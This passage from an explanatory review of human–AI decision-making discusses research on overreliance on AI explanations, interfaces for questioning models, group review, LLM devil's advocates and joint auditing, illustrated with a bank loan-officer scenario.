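The last two rows are the most serious problem for the account, which can explain why an explanation fails to help but not why one makes people accept more wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. An explanation can therefore make the output both easier to check and more convincing. Which effect is larger probably depends on the format. Written maze directions were tedious to follow but didn't increase overreliance, perhaps because a list of turns doesn't read like an argument.

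The account is also hard to refute as it stands, because someone can always say afterwards that a task was too easy or an explanation too difficult. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues got their results because the reviews were too easy to need an explanation and the explanations for the logic questions were too hard to follow. The first suggestion is plausible, since participants took about 17 seconds per review. But Vasconcelos and colleagues also explain their own result for medium mazes by saying that the mazes may not have been hard enough. A stricter test would be to measure how long people need to do the task and to check the explanation, and predict the result before running the experiment.

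Despite these weaknesses, the account helps separate explanations that people can check from those they can't. The maze path was easy to check because the walls were on the same screen. A citation in a contract summary is also easy to check, since the lawyer can read clause 17 in a minute instead of all 20 pages. The SHAP chart for the loan is harder to check, because nothing on it would look wrong if the payment record were false. It does tell the officer which record to look at first, which may save him time if the applicant's bank statement is one click away. If he has to request the statement by letter, he may well accept the refusal without checking it.

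### Crowd workers and trained staff

Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. The interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, reduced it in five and had no clear effect in six.

Trained staff might do better because they can compare an explanation with what they know. Bansal and colleagues mention medical experts who examined an additive model for pneumonia and saw that it gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death. The experts suspected that the model had learned a false pattern, which a crowd worker might have accepted. However, they were inspecting the whole model at their own pace, which is closer to a validator's work than to that of a doctor or loan officer with a queue of cases and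 much less time for each explanation.

Experience can also make people worse at using advice. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken. Without feedback, a loan officer with twenty years in the job has little chance to find out whether he is right to trust his own judgement.

Evidence from workplaces is scarcer and less direct. Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. Workers who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't test whether people caught mistakes. None of the experiments above followed professionals through their ordinary work over months.

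For a bank, the comparisons between designs are probably a better guide than the effect sizes. Officers, like crowd workers, will probably check more when checking is easy. It is much less clear how often they would check, because a salary, a manager and a real applicant give them different motives from the crowd workers' 50-cent bonus.

The model was also wrong more often in the experiments by Bansal, Vasconcelos, Mishra and their colleagues than in the earlier bank example. Its error rate was between 16% and 35%, so participants saw mistakes often and had reason to look for them. If only 5% of the bank's refusals are mistakes, an officer who reviews 80 a day will see about four.

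## Interfaces for questioning a model

If the loan officer doubts the 0.90, his options depend on the *explanation interface*, the screens or dialogue through which a person sees and questions explanations. A form that lets him edit the debt and score the file again will show him in seconds whether a lower debt would have changed the refusal. He would have to guess if he had only a printed chart. Both interfaces can use the same model and explanation methods.

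| Interface | What the officer can do | What the software does in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Static report | Read it | Nothing |
| Dashboard | Switch between several explanations of one case | Computes and displays the one he picks |
| What-if editor | Change values in the applicant's file | Scores the altered file |
| Conversation | Pick or type a question, then a follow-up | Runs an explanation method and puts the result into words |
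| Editable explanation | Rewrite the rules that describe the model | Changes the model to follow the new rules |
| Evidence for and against | Consider approval and refusal in turn | Lists what supports each option, without recommending one |

### Why more explanations don't correct a misreading

A static report takes little work to produce, and every reviewer of a case sees the same thing. Its main weakness is that people use it for questions it doesn't contain enough information to answer. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. They all studied the case of Alex, whose request for a higher credit limit had received a low score. They saw a SHAP bar chart, then a counterfactual, then curves showing how Alex's score would change as each feature varied. With each explanation,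 they had to work out which features mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what would raise the score to 50. None of the three explanations was enough to answer all four questions.

The participants usually understood what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed and made up a rule for getting one. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine ranked features by the slope or shape of the curves. A loan officer who made the first mistake would read "with no missed payment, the score would be 0.40" and conclude that debt hardly mattered, although debt moves this applicant's score by 0.35. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, because they hide details that would show readers what they can't conclude.

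The same people then saw all three explanations together on a dashboard. It contained everything they needed, but they tended to keep using whichever explanation they found most intuitive. One participant had ranked the features by their curves, found a similar ranking in the bar chart, and took this as proof that curves can rank features. Others ignored explanations that didn't fit what they already believed. An ordinary chatbot also often failed to correct the misreadings, because it answered each question with a suitable explanation but never said why the earlier one couldn't answer it. The nine interviews show that adding charts to a screen may leave a misreading in place, but they are too few to show how common these mistakes are.

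### A what-if query and a follow-up

Suppose the officer suspects that the missed payment in the woman's file is a clerical error. He changes the number of missed payments from one to zero in a what-if editor, and the software scores the altered file at 0.40. The refusal therefore depends on this entry, so he checks her bank statement and finds that she did miss the payment.

The officer now wonders whether a smaller debt would have been enough for approval, and types "And with low debt?" into a chat window beside the editor. The answer depends on whether the software keeps his earlier change. If it does, it evaluates an applicant with low debt and no missed payment, who scores 0.20 and is approved. If it goes back to the woman's real file and changes only the debt, the score is 0.55 and she is still refused. The officer wants the second score, because he has just confirmed that the missed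 payment is real. A reply of 0.20 would mislead him even though the model and the calculation had worked correctly. He could catch the mistake if the screen listed the altered values next to each score.

### From a typed question to a worded answer

TalkToModel was an early system for this kind of conversation about a predictive model. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes three components: a dialogue engine that interprets the question and generates a response, an execution component that constructs the explanation, and the interface where the conversation happens. The table shows how such a system handles the officer's question about debt.

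| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | The software reads a what-if question about low debt, starting from the real file | It starts from the file without the missed payment and reports 0.20 |
| Choose a method | It chooses to score one altered file | It chooses a partial dependence plot, which gives an average of 0.27 for low debt |
| Run the method | The model returns 0.55 | The altered file describes someone who could hardly exist |
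| Word the answer | "With low debt, her score would be 0.55, which is still a refusal" | The reply adds that paying off the debt would make her a safer borrower |

Choosing the wrong method can be as harmful as misreading the question. An officer who mistook the average of 0.27 for the woman's own score would think low debt would get her approved.

Xuan and colleagues built their chatbots so that a language model interprets the question and picks a method from a fixed list, and ordinary code runs that method on the predictive model. TalkToModel used a separately trained model to interpret questions. Having code produce the numbers makes invented results less likely, but the language model still writes the sentence around them. It might present the missed payment's SHAP value as the amount by which her score would fall without it, a false claim that could be mistaken for a restatement of the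 chart.

In Slack and colleagues' evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel over existing systems to understand a disease prediction model, and 85% of machine learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures show that people liked the system, but not whether it helped anyone notice a wrong prediction.

### Dashboard against conversation

He and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which 306 people recruited online each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw the model's advice and made a final decision. They earned a 5p bonus for each correct final decision. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot without advice, people were right about 60% of the time.

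The groups, of 61 or 62 people each, differed in how they could question the advice:

- no explanation
- a dashboard with five methods: SHAP, a counterfactual, a partial dependence plot, a what-if editor and the path through a decision tree
- a conversation that offered the same five methods through buttons and menus
- the same conversation, steered towards the three features that the participant had named as most important
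- a typed conversation with an agent, built on the language model GPT-4, that chose among the five methods

The table includes relative AI reliance (switching when only the model was right) and relative self-reliance (holding firm when only the participant was right).

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation with buttons | Steered conversation | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
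| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average session | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

All four groups with explanations followed the model more, and gave up more of their own correct decisions, than the group without them. Self-reliance fell by about half with the dashboard and by four-fifths with the agent, a significant difference between the two. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and none reached the 70% that people would have scored by accepting every output. The conversation with buttons raised relative AI reliance compared with no explanation, but the test across groups (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the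 researchers had set to account for testing several hypotheses.

Each participant saw only three cases where the model was wrong, so self-reliance is measured very roughly for any one person, and the group averages are more informative. All the groups made a decision before they saw the advice, a step that reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. In this study, it didn't stop people who were given explanations from abandoning correct decisions.

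The results for understanding are no better. People who used the dashboard rated their own understanding about the same as people who used the button conversations. The researchers also compared the three features each participant considered most important with SHAP's ranking, and people who talked to the agent did significantly worse than the other three groups that received explanations.

Trust rose on only one of three scales, the one that measured whether people found the system understandable and predictable. The dashboard and both button conversations scored higher on this scale than no explanation, but did not differ significantly from each other. According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, which is more than these tests support.

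The agent also took the most time to use. Sessions with it lasted 40 minutes longer than those without explanations, or roughly four extra minutes per application. An officer with six minutes for each refusal could hardly spare that, even if it improved his decisions.

### An illusion of understanding

He and colleagues attribute the overreliance to the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. On this account, an explanation gives the officer a feeling of understanding, a fluent conversation strengthens that feeling, and the officer stops looking for mistakes.

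Participants who found the explanations more useful, or felt they understood the features better, were less likely to keep their own correct decisions (correlations of about −0.3). Those who used the agent were the worst at identifying the features that mattered and overrelied the most.

However, people whose chosen features matched SHAP's ranking more closely also had lower self-reliance, again with a correlation of about −0.3. They had a better grasp of what the model relied on, so an illusion of understanding doesn't explain their behaviour well. They may have started to weigh features as the model does, including where it is wrong. A direct test of the illusion would have people rate their understanding, write down how the model works, and then rate their understanding again.

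The agent may also have influenced participants because they could mistake its replies for a second opinion. Some of the 1,946 messages they sent asked for its opinion, such as whether an application was creditworthy, but the explanations behind its replies came from the same model. The researchers added this group after their preregistered comparison, so its result needs to be repeated with all participants randomly assigned at the same time.

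### Correcting a misreading

The Explanation Navigator is Xuan and colleagues' attempt to fix the misreadings they found in their interviews. It keeps a description of what each explanation method can and can't establish, and handles a question in four steps:

1. Identify what the person wants to learn.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can provide it.
3. If it can't, explain why.
4. Show another explanation that can, and leave the original one visible for comparison.

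Suppose the officer is looking at the SHAP chart and asks whether low debt would have led to approval. The reply would explain that the chart compares the woman with a reference applicant and doesn't show the effect of changing only her debt. It would then give the re-scored result of 0.55.

The researchers tested the design with 316 people, who saw either SHAP charts or curves for individual applicants. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. Another used a chatbot that described an explanation's limits but offered no alternative, and a third used the full Navigator. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

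| Unanswerable questions that people recognised | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the questions that the explanation could answer rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for the SHAP chart and by about 13 percentage points for the curves. This suggests that the chatbot did not merely teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often, which should have lowered their accuracy on these questions. People who were told only about the explanation's limits also rated the SHAP chart as less detailed, while those who were given an alternative explanation as well did not.

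The full Navigator clearly did better than explaining limits alone. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement over the explanation-only group came from the design. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant, so they spent longer on the material, and no group used an ordinary chatbot for comparison. The experiment also measured how well people read explanations, not how well they made decisions, and an officer who knows what a SHAP chart does not show might still accept a wrong refusal.

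### Explanations that a reviewer can edit

An officer who disagrees with a model's reasons can usually only override its decision, one case at a time. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a system that lets people rewrite the reasons. CoExplain fits a small decision tree to a neural network as a surrogate, and the user can add, remove or change the tree's rules. The software then converts the edited tree into a neural network that makes the same decisions, so the edits change the model as well as its explanation.

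The user can also ask for suggested improvements. The software then trains the new network further, minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions on the training data. The second penalises decisions that differ from those of the user's rules, and the third penalises rules arranged differently from the user's. Two sliders set $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$, so users who are sure of their rules can keep the suggestions close to them.

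Chen and colleagues compared three versions of an interface with 43 people at a university, who worked on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Participants first received guideline rules drawn from different data than the model's training data, so that their knowledge would conflict with the model. Some could only read the model's rules, some could edit them by hand, and some could edit them with suggestions. All participants then tried to predict the model's outputs.

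| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's outputs predicted correctly: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Model's outputs predicted correctly: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Model's outputs predicted correctly: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data matching the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
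| Average editing time | None | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

People who edited the rules predicted the model's outputs much better, but their edits had changed the model, so they were predicting something they had partly written themselves. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The result therefore doesn't show that editing helps people understand the original model. The experiment also didn't measure whether participants accepted wrong outputs.

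Editing by hand lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on the model's original kind of data. Edited models did better on data that matched the guidelines, though the overall difference between the three versions on that data was not statistically significant. Whether editing helps a bank therefore depends on whether the officer's knowledge fits future applicants better than the training data does. His edits may reflect useful knowledge, such as the recent closure of the town's largest employer, or a prejudice. The software's suggestions can catch some bad rules, but participants accepted about 90% of the suggestions, so people may come to rely on them too much.

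An officer's edit to the model would also change the decisions for every other applicant. A bank could let him edit a test copy and have the validator compare it with the original on past cases before the edit affects real applicants.

### Evidence for and against

Most of these interfaces explain a recommendation that the model has already made, which encourages people to look for reasons to accept it. Miller (2023) proposed an alternative called *evaluative AI*, which leaves out the recommendation and shows people evidence for and against the decisions they are considering. The officer would see neither the 0.90 nor the word "refuse". The screen might instead list the missed payment and the high debt under refusal, and a steady income and the repayment of an earlier loan under approval. He would have to weigh the two lists himself, although the model would still determine what goes into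 them.

He et al. based their steered conversation on Miller's idea. For instance, if a participant named income as an important feature, the software offered to show how income affected the model's predictions. The steered conversation produced no significant difference in trust or reliance compared with the ordinary button conversation. But participants still saw the model's advice, so we can't infer from this result how people would decide without a recommendation.

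In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma and colleagues (2025) designed a system in which a person and an AI each assess the separate factors in a case, then discuss where they differ before the person makes a final decision. A language model conducts the discussion, using assessments from a separate predictive model. In an exploratory experiment on graduate admissions, people using this system relied on the AI more appropriately and made better decisions than people using a conventional explanation assistant.

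That result suggests that a conversation's subject may matter more than its fluency. In the loan case, the discussion might start from the model giving heavy weight to one missed payment that the officer considers minor. The officer could then use the bank statement to settle that specific disagreement. By contrast, the agent tested by He and colleagues mostly answered questions about advice the participant had already seen. However, the two experiments used different tasks and software, so they can't show which design choice made the difference.

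### Reviewing explanations by the thousand

The bank's lawyer can question one contract summary at a time, but someone responsible for 10,000 summaries has to decide which ones to open. *ExCritique*, the tool that Hossain and colleagues built for a similar problem, helps people find faulty explanations from models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. It gives each explanation three scores between 0 and 1:

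- *Visual fidelity* is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms.
- *Concept attribution* is the share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.
- *Contrastiveness* measures how much better the explanation supports the chosen answer than the alternatives.

For contrastiveness, the software hides the answer words in the explanation, and another model estimates the probability $p_k$ that the remaining text supports answer $k$. The score for the chosen answer $c$ is

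$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{p_c}{\sum_k p_k}$$

In one example, a model described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, when the correct answer was competitive. Its explanation mentioned both animals, so it scored a perfect 1.00 for concept attribution, but only 0.33 for visual fidelity. Contrastiveness was about 0.915/(0.915 + 0.995) = 0.48, because the explanation supported the correct answer slightly better than it supported the model's answer.

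The user sees how each score is distributed across the dataset and can filter by several scores at once, for example to find explanations that cover the right things but make unsupported claims. Opening a case shows the evidence behind its scores, including the questions that the second model answered about the image. Users need this evidence because the scores can be wrong too. In one case, a model mistook a black shirt for a white one, and the contrastiveness score was close to zero. This low score was hard to interpret because hiding the colour words had left almost nothing to judge.

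Sixteen people with experience of building or evaluating machine learning systems spent ten minutes with *ExCritique* and ten with a spreadsheet-style interface. The spreadsheet contained the same information and allowed sorting, but had no interactive filters. Participants flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems with *ExCritique* and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. The 95% range for the difference, 0.04 to 1.47, only just excludes zero. Nobody independently checked whether the flagged cases were real problems, so the tool may have helped people find more faults or only made them more suspicious.

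Some participants preferred the spreadsheet's simpler view for concentrating on individual cases. The spreadsheet also had a slightly higher average usability score (72.5 out of 100, against 69.7 for *ExCritique*), and several people found *ExCritique*'s map of cases cluttered. For the contract summaries, the bank could offer both views. A filter could find summaries that have only correct citations but cover few of the terms on the lawyer's checklist, and a plain list would then be enough for reading them one by one.

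### Design rules

The studies support the following rules for a review interface, though some have firmer evidence than others.

- **Explain a limit before offering another explanation.** The Navigator experiment supports this directly for reading explanations, but nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.
- **Show the method, the starting file and every altered value beside each answer.** No experiment here tested this rule. It follows from the ways a typed question can go wrong, and it costs little to implement.
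- **Don't let a chatbot pass for a second opinion.** If the officer asks whether the woman is creditworthy, the reply should direct him to evidence on both sides and make clear that any score comes from the same model.
- **Test the interface on cases where the model is wrong.** Ratings of usefulness are a poor substitute, since people who gave higher ratings in the loan experiment were less likely to keep their correct decisions.
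- **Keep edits away from the live model until a validator has tested them.** The loss of accuracy in the editing experiment shows how much a sensible-looking rule can cost.
- **Add features only for a task that needs them.** Filters help someone searching thousands of cases, but an officer with one file may need only the score, a what-if editor and a link to the bank statement.

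## Reviewing a model as a group

A loan officer can use a good what-if editor to find out that a refusal depends on one missed payment. But he can't easily find out on his own whether the model handles such payments badly in general, and he needs colleagues to change the model if it does.

Suppose the woman with the 0.90 score says she missed the payment because a direct debit failed while she was changing banks, and that she paid a week later. The officer knows from experience that this happens to reliable customers. A data analyst can look up past borrowers with the same history and count how many defaulted. The credit manager can approve an exception and order a change to the model.

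*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where missing knowledge of this kind held up a customer-support chatbot. The first version drew its answers from the company's manuals, which often differed from how the support staff solved problems in practice. The engineers rebuilt the chatbot around procedures written by people and gave the support staff a web page for updating topics and logging questions that the chatbot couldn't resolve. This account comes from the diaries of two engineers who built the system, so it is better evidence of how the work went than of how good the new answers were.

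### What a group can spoil

People in a group may adjust their opinions to fit everyone else's, which psychologists call *conformity*. In *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025) describe *groupthink* as an extreme form, in which members do little critical or independent thinking and may choose badly as a result. At the bank, a junior officer may drop a sound objection once the manager has spoken. The whole group may also defer to the model's score as they would to a very experienced colleague's opinion. When three reviewers share a file, each may assume that one of the others has read the bank statement.

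A little arithmetic shows how much a group can lose this way. Suppose each of three reviewers, working alone, would object to a mistaken refusal 40% of the time, and their judgements are independent. Then

$$P(\text{at least one objects}) = 1 - 0.6^3 \approx 0.78, \qquad P(\text{most object}) = 3(0.4)^2(0.6) + 0.4^3 \approx 0.35$$

A group of three reviewers that investigates every objection would look into 78% of the mistakes. A group that votes would overturn only 35%, fewer than the 40% that one reviewer would catch alone, because the two who missed a mistake usually outvote the one who noticed it. If everyone copies the first speaker, the group does no better than one reviewer.

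Investigating every objection takes time, though. If each reviewer also objects to 10% of the correct refusals, 27% of those refusals will draw at least one objection. With 80 refusals a day, four of them mistaken, all three reviewers would have to read all 80 files and then discuss about 24 of them to find three mistakes. A bank therefore has time for joint review of only some cases, such as those an officer finds puzzling, groups of similar complaints, and a small random sample.

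### Groups and individuals with the same advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals. The 326 participants, all crowd workers, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, they saw eight facts and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that several American states have used. After nine practice cases with the right answers, 93 people judged six new cases alone, and 233 people in 92 groups discussed six cases in a chatroom until they agreed. Each correct prediction earned a 40-cent bonus.

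Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy, or in how well they understood which facts affected COMPAS's predictions. But groups followed those predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. When groups overturned a wrong prediction, they were more confident about it than individuals were. Groups also gave COMPAS more of the credit for correct decisions.

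The accuracy result is weak evidence about groups that use a better model. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the 30 defendants from whom the researchers drew the cases. If groups agreed with it 10 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would rise by 10 × (0.567 − 0.433), or about 1.3 points, which would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same increase in agreement would raise accuracy by 9 points, even though the group would catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

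In the chat logs, members used the program's prediction as the starting point for their own opinions and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed, which may explain why groups relied on it more. Groups whose members had weighed race and the seriousness of the charge differently from one another in an earlier test relied on it less, but were no more accurate. Choosing a varied group may therefore reduce reliance on the program without helping people tell good advice from bad.

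COMPAS was also biased. Among the 30 defendants, it wrongly predicted reoffending for 44% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 11% of the white defendants who did not. The gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants was smaller for groups than for individuals, but this was only one of the researchers' three main measures of fairness.

Some features of the experiment limit what a bank can learn from it. Nobody saw an explanation of the predictions. The members were strangers with animal avatars, so there was no manager to defer to. Assignment was not fully random, because people who waited more than five minutes for a group to form had to work alone. However, the two sets of people had performed about equally in the practice cases. Everyone also saw the program's prediction before the discussion began, which made it easy to use as a starting point.

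### A joint review, step by step

The bank can arrange a review so that neither the model nor the manager speaks first. In the case of the failed direct debit, it might go like this:

1. **Each person judges alone.** The officer, the analyst and the manager read the application and the bank statement without seeing the score. Each writes down a decision and the main reason for it. The officer would approve the loan, and the other two would refuse it because of the debt.
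2. **The software reveals the model's output and explanation to everyone at once.** The model gives 0.90, with a SHAP value of 0.425 for the missed payment and 0.275 for the debt.
3. **The group lists its disagreements.** The officer thinks that the missed payment is irrelevant, while the model gives it the most weight. The analyst and the manager worry more about the debt.
4. **The group tests each disagreement.** Without the missed payment, the score falls to 0.40, so the refusal depends on it. The analyst then finds 60 past borrowers who missed a payment while changing banks. The model gives them an average default probability of 0.60, but only 15 of them defaulted.
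5. **A named person decides.** The manager, whom the bank chose for this role before the meeting, approves the loan.
6. **Someone records the reason and sends it to whoever can fix the model.** The developer receives the 60 cases and a request to separate these missed payments from others, with a date for a reply.

The fourth step needs both kinds of test, because a what-if query shows how the model treats a missed payment, but only the past loans can show whether that treatment is right. The bank had approved all 60 borrowers, so they are a favourable sample, and the developer should check more cases before changing anything.

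Writing down a decision first keeps the manager and the model from influencing the officer's objection. Herrmann recommends the same order for individual staff. The bank could also hide who wrote each judgement. Jannach and colleagues mention anonymity as a possible remedy for conformity, but warn that it may damage trust in the system. Anonymity would also achieve little among three people with different jobs, because they could guess who wrote each answer from the reasons given.

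Naming the decision-maker beforehand deals with diffused responsibility. Suksakul and colleagues found that authority over an AI system often shifted beyond formal roles, depending on people's expertise and their confidence in its outputs. That flexibility can bring in the right expert, but it can also leave nobody answerable for the result. None of the experiments in this section tested the six steps together, so a bank that adopts them should compare the mistakes its groups catch with those that single officers catch on the same past cases.

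### What the shared screen needs

The screen should show every reviewer the same file, altered values and model version. Otherwise, if the officer has set the missed payments to zero and the analyst hasn't, one sees 0.40 and the other 0.90, and they may argue about the applicant when they should be comparing settings. Jannach and colleagues recommend a shared representation of the choice, which can include each member's preferences. For the loan, this could be a list of the three written judgements beside the model's output, hidden until everybody has submitted one.

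Reviewers should attach each comment to a particular explanation. If the officer writes "This was a failed direct debit" next to the bar for the missed payment in the SHAP chart, the analyst can see which number the officer is disputing. If the officer sent the same comment in a separate email, the analyst might not know whether it referred to the real file, the altered file or last week's version of the model.

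Different roles also need different views. *Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the person affected plain reasons and next steps, an auditor decision logs and checks for consistency across cases, and a regulator documents linking each decision to the applicable rules. But separate views can create false disagreements, for example if the officer reads a counterfactual and the analyst reads a SHAP chart, so each should be able to open the other's view.

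Reviewers can also learn from how colleagues treated similar outputs. Ehsan and colleagues proposed showing this history in 2021 under the name *social transparency*. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes it as adding four facts to an AI system's output: who did what, when and why. It requires no change to the model and works even if nobody can see inside it. For the woman's application, the screen might show this:

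| Who | What | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officer, another branch | Approved despite a score of 0.81 | March | Payment missed during a change of bank |
| Loan officer, same branch | Kept the refusal at 0.88 | May | Two further payments missed since |
| Credit manager | Approved despite a score of 0.86 | June | Bank statement showed payment six days late |

The reasons contain information that SHAP can't provide, because the model has no feature for a failed direct debit. Without the last column, the table would only show the officer that colleagues often overturn such refusals, and he might follow them as uncritically as he would follow the model. To avoid this, he should also see the history only after writing down his own decision. The bank also needs to mark decisions that later turned out badly, or one officer's mistake could become a precedent for everyone else.

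Finally, the screen needs a way to *escalate* a case, which means passing it to someone with more knowledge or authority. A button alone may not be enough, since a busy officer has little reason to press it. The software could escalate some cases automatically. If a disagreement remains after testing, the case should go to the manager. If officers have overturned three refusals for the same reason, it should go to the validator, because a repeated reason suggests a fault in the model. Whoever receives a case also needs to know what has already happened. In Herrmann's example from equipment maintenance, the service team must be able to understand why an operator overrode an alarm.

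### A language model as devil's advocate

Software can raise objections when nobody in the group does. In 2024 work by Chiang and others, a language model acted as a *devil's advocate*, arguing against a position to test it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) reports that the model argued against either the AI recommendation or the group's majority opinion.

Software that plays devil's advocate can oppose either the model or the majority of the group. When the group is about to accept a refusal by the model, both versions would argue for the applicant. But if most members want to overturn the model's decision, the version that opposes the majority would defend that decision and could talk the group out of a correction. A bank worried mainly about overreliance should therefore have the software challenge the model.

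A devil's advocate may also help junior staff to speak up. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant felt less isolated because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that the extra effort was worthwhile if the group would reach the same decision anyway. The paper proposes a hypothetical model in which moderate challenge could improve decisions and make groups more willing to use the tool, while too much could overload and annoy them. The participants' remarks describe how the discussion felt, not whether the group decided correctly.

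*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives the instructions for a language model that plays devil's advocate when a group is choosing the best of several applicants. The model has to state the current consensus, pick a rival candidate and argue for that person in no more than 75 words. It must not invent facts or claim that some attributes matter more than others. A bank would need similar limits, because a fluent objection based on an invented fact could reverse a sound decision. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) considers counterargument and mediation as ways to support people who disagree with a more powerful majority. In the loan meeting, the software might object to the manager's view itself or ask her to answer the officer's objection.

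When the officer has already written down an objection, asking her to answer it seems better than using a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate opposes every consensus, so its objection is no evidence that the group is wrong. An officer objects to only some refusals, and his objection may rest on a phone call that the software has no record of.

### Users and developers as joint auditors

A language model can fail in ways its developers never thought to test. Users may notice these failures because they know the work the model is used for or belong to a group that its outputs misrepresent. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a workflow and a software system for auditing generative AI with both users and industry practitioners. It suggests design guidelines based on a user study and interviews with both groups. Interviews can show what practitioners need in a report before they can act on it. To learn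 how many faults a joint audit misses, a company would have to plant known faults and count how many the auditors find.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) adds AI agents to a similar process. The table applies the paper's workflow to the bank's contract summaries, with the bank's lawyers as auditors.

| Phase | What people do | What the agents do | At the bank |
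|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Auditors try prompts and inspect the responses | Propose prompts that might expose a failure | A lawyer requests summaries of contracts with unusual notice terms |
| Deliberate | Auditors reflect on a harmful output and report it | List possible failures and draft the report | She confirms that a summary gives 30 days' notice where the contract says 90 |
| Interpret | Practitioners review the combined findings | Combine reports from many sessions on a dashboard | The developers see the same error in several sessions |

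The agents could save auditors a lot of writing, but they could also make the audits less independent. If twelve lawyers start from the same suggested prompts, they may all find the same fault and all miss another, and the dashboard would make that one discovery look like twelve. This would be less of a problem if each lawyer first tried a few prompts of her own. The reports should also record which prompts came from an agent.

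### Explanation as teamwork in maintenance

Herrmann studied two companies that use AI for *predictive maintenance*, which means using sensor data to find equipment faults before a breakdown. One was the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, with about 1,500 staff. He drew on company documents and interviews with a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. Early tests of the system produced many false alarms, and an operator had to inspect the machine after each one. When an alarm was false, or a machine broke down without an alarm, operators and specialists often worked out together whether to change the system's rules.

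The managers and operators disagreed about who should be able to make such changes. Managers considered allowing only a few *key users* to make them, partly because they feared staff would alter the alarm thresholds to avoid work. Operators thought the key users would know too little about the individual machines. Herrmann describes an alternative in which operators make provisional changes themselves, and a team reviews past cases before making any change permanent. This resembles letting the loan officer edit a test copy of the model.

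The second company makes pumps and monitors them for its customers. Its software includes fixed rules and a machine learning model that flags unusual readings. A flagged reading may be an early sign of a breakdown or a rare but harmless event, and the model can't distinguish between the two. A data analyst works out which combination of readings triggered the alert, and a service technician judges what it means for the pump. Once they understand the cause, they protect the customer's equipment and add a fixed rule for it. The next time it happens, the software can display the rule that raised the alarm, so their explanation saves work on later cases.

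Herrmann derives ten patterns for organising AI from these cases and from other research. Three of them differ greatly in how much work they require:

| Pattern | Who explains an output | Effort | Possible benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a powerful tool | One trained operator, alone | Low | Quick decisions and personal control | The operator may not cope with a complex model, and others don't learn from the case |
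| Explanation as a shared task | Analysts and technicians together | High | A sounder reading of the alert, and rules for later cases | Managers must set aside working time |
| Learning across the organisation | The team, with other departments and partners | Very high | Better products as well as better alerts | More people with conflicting interests |

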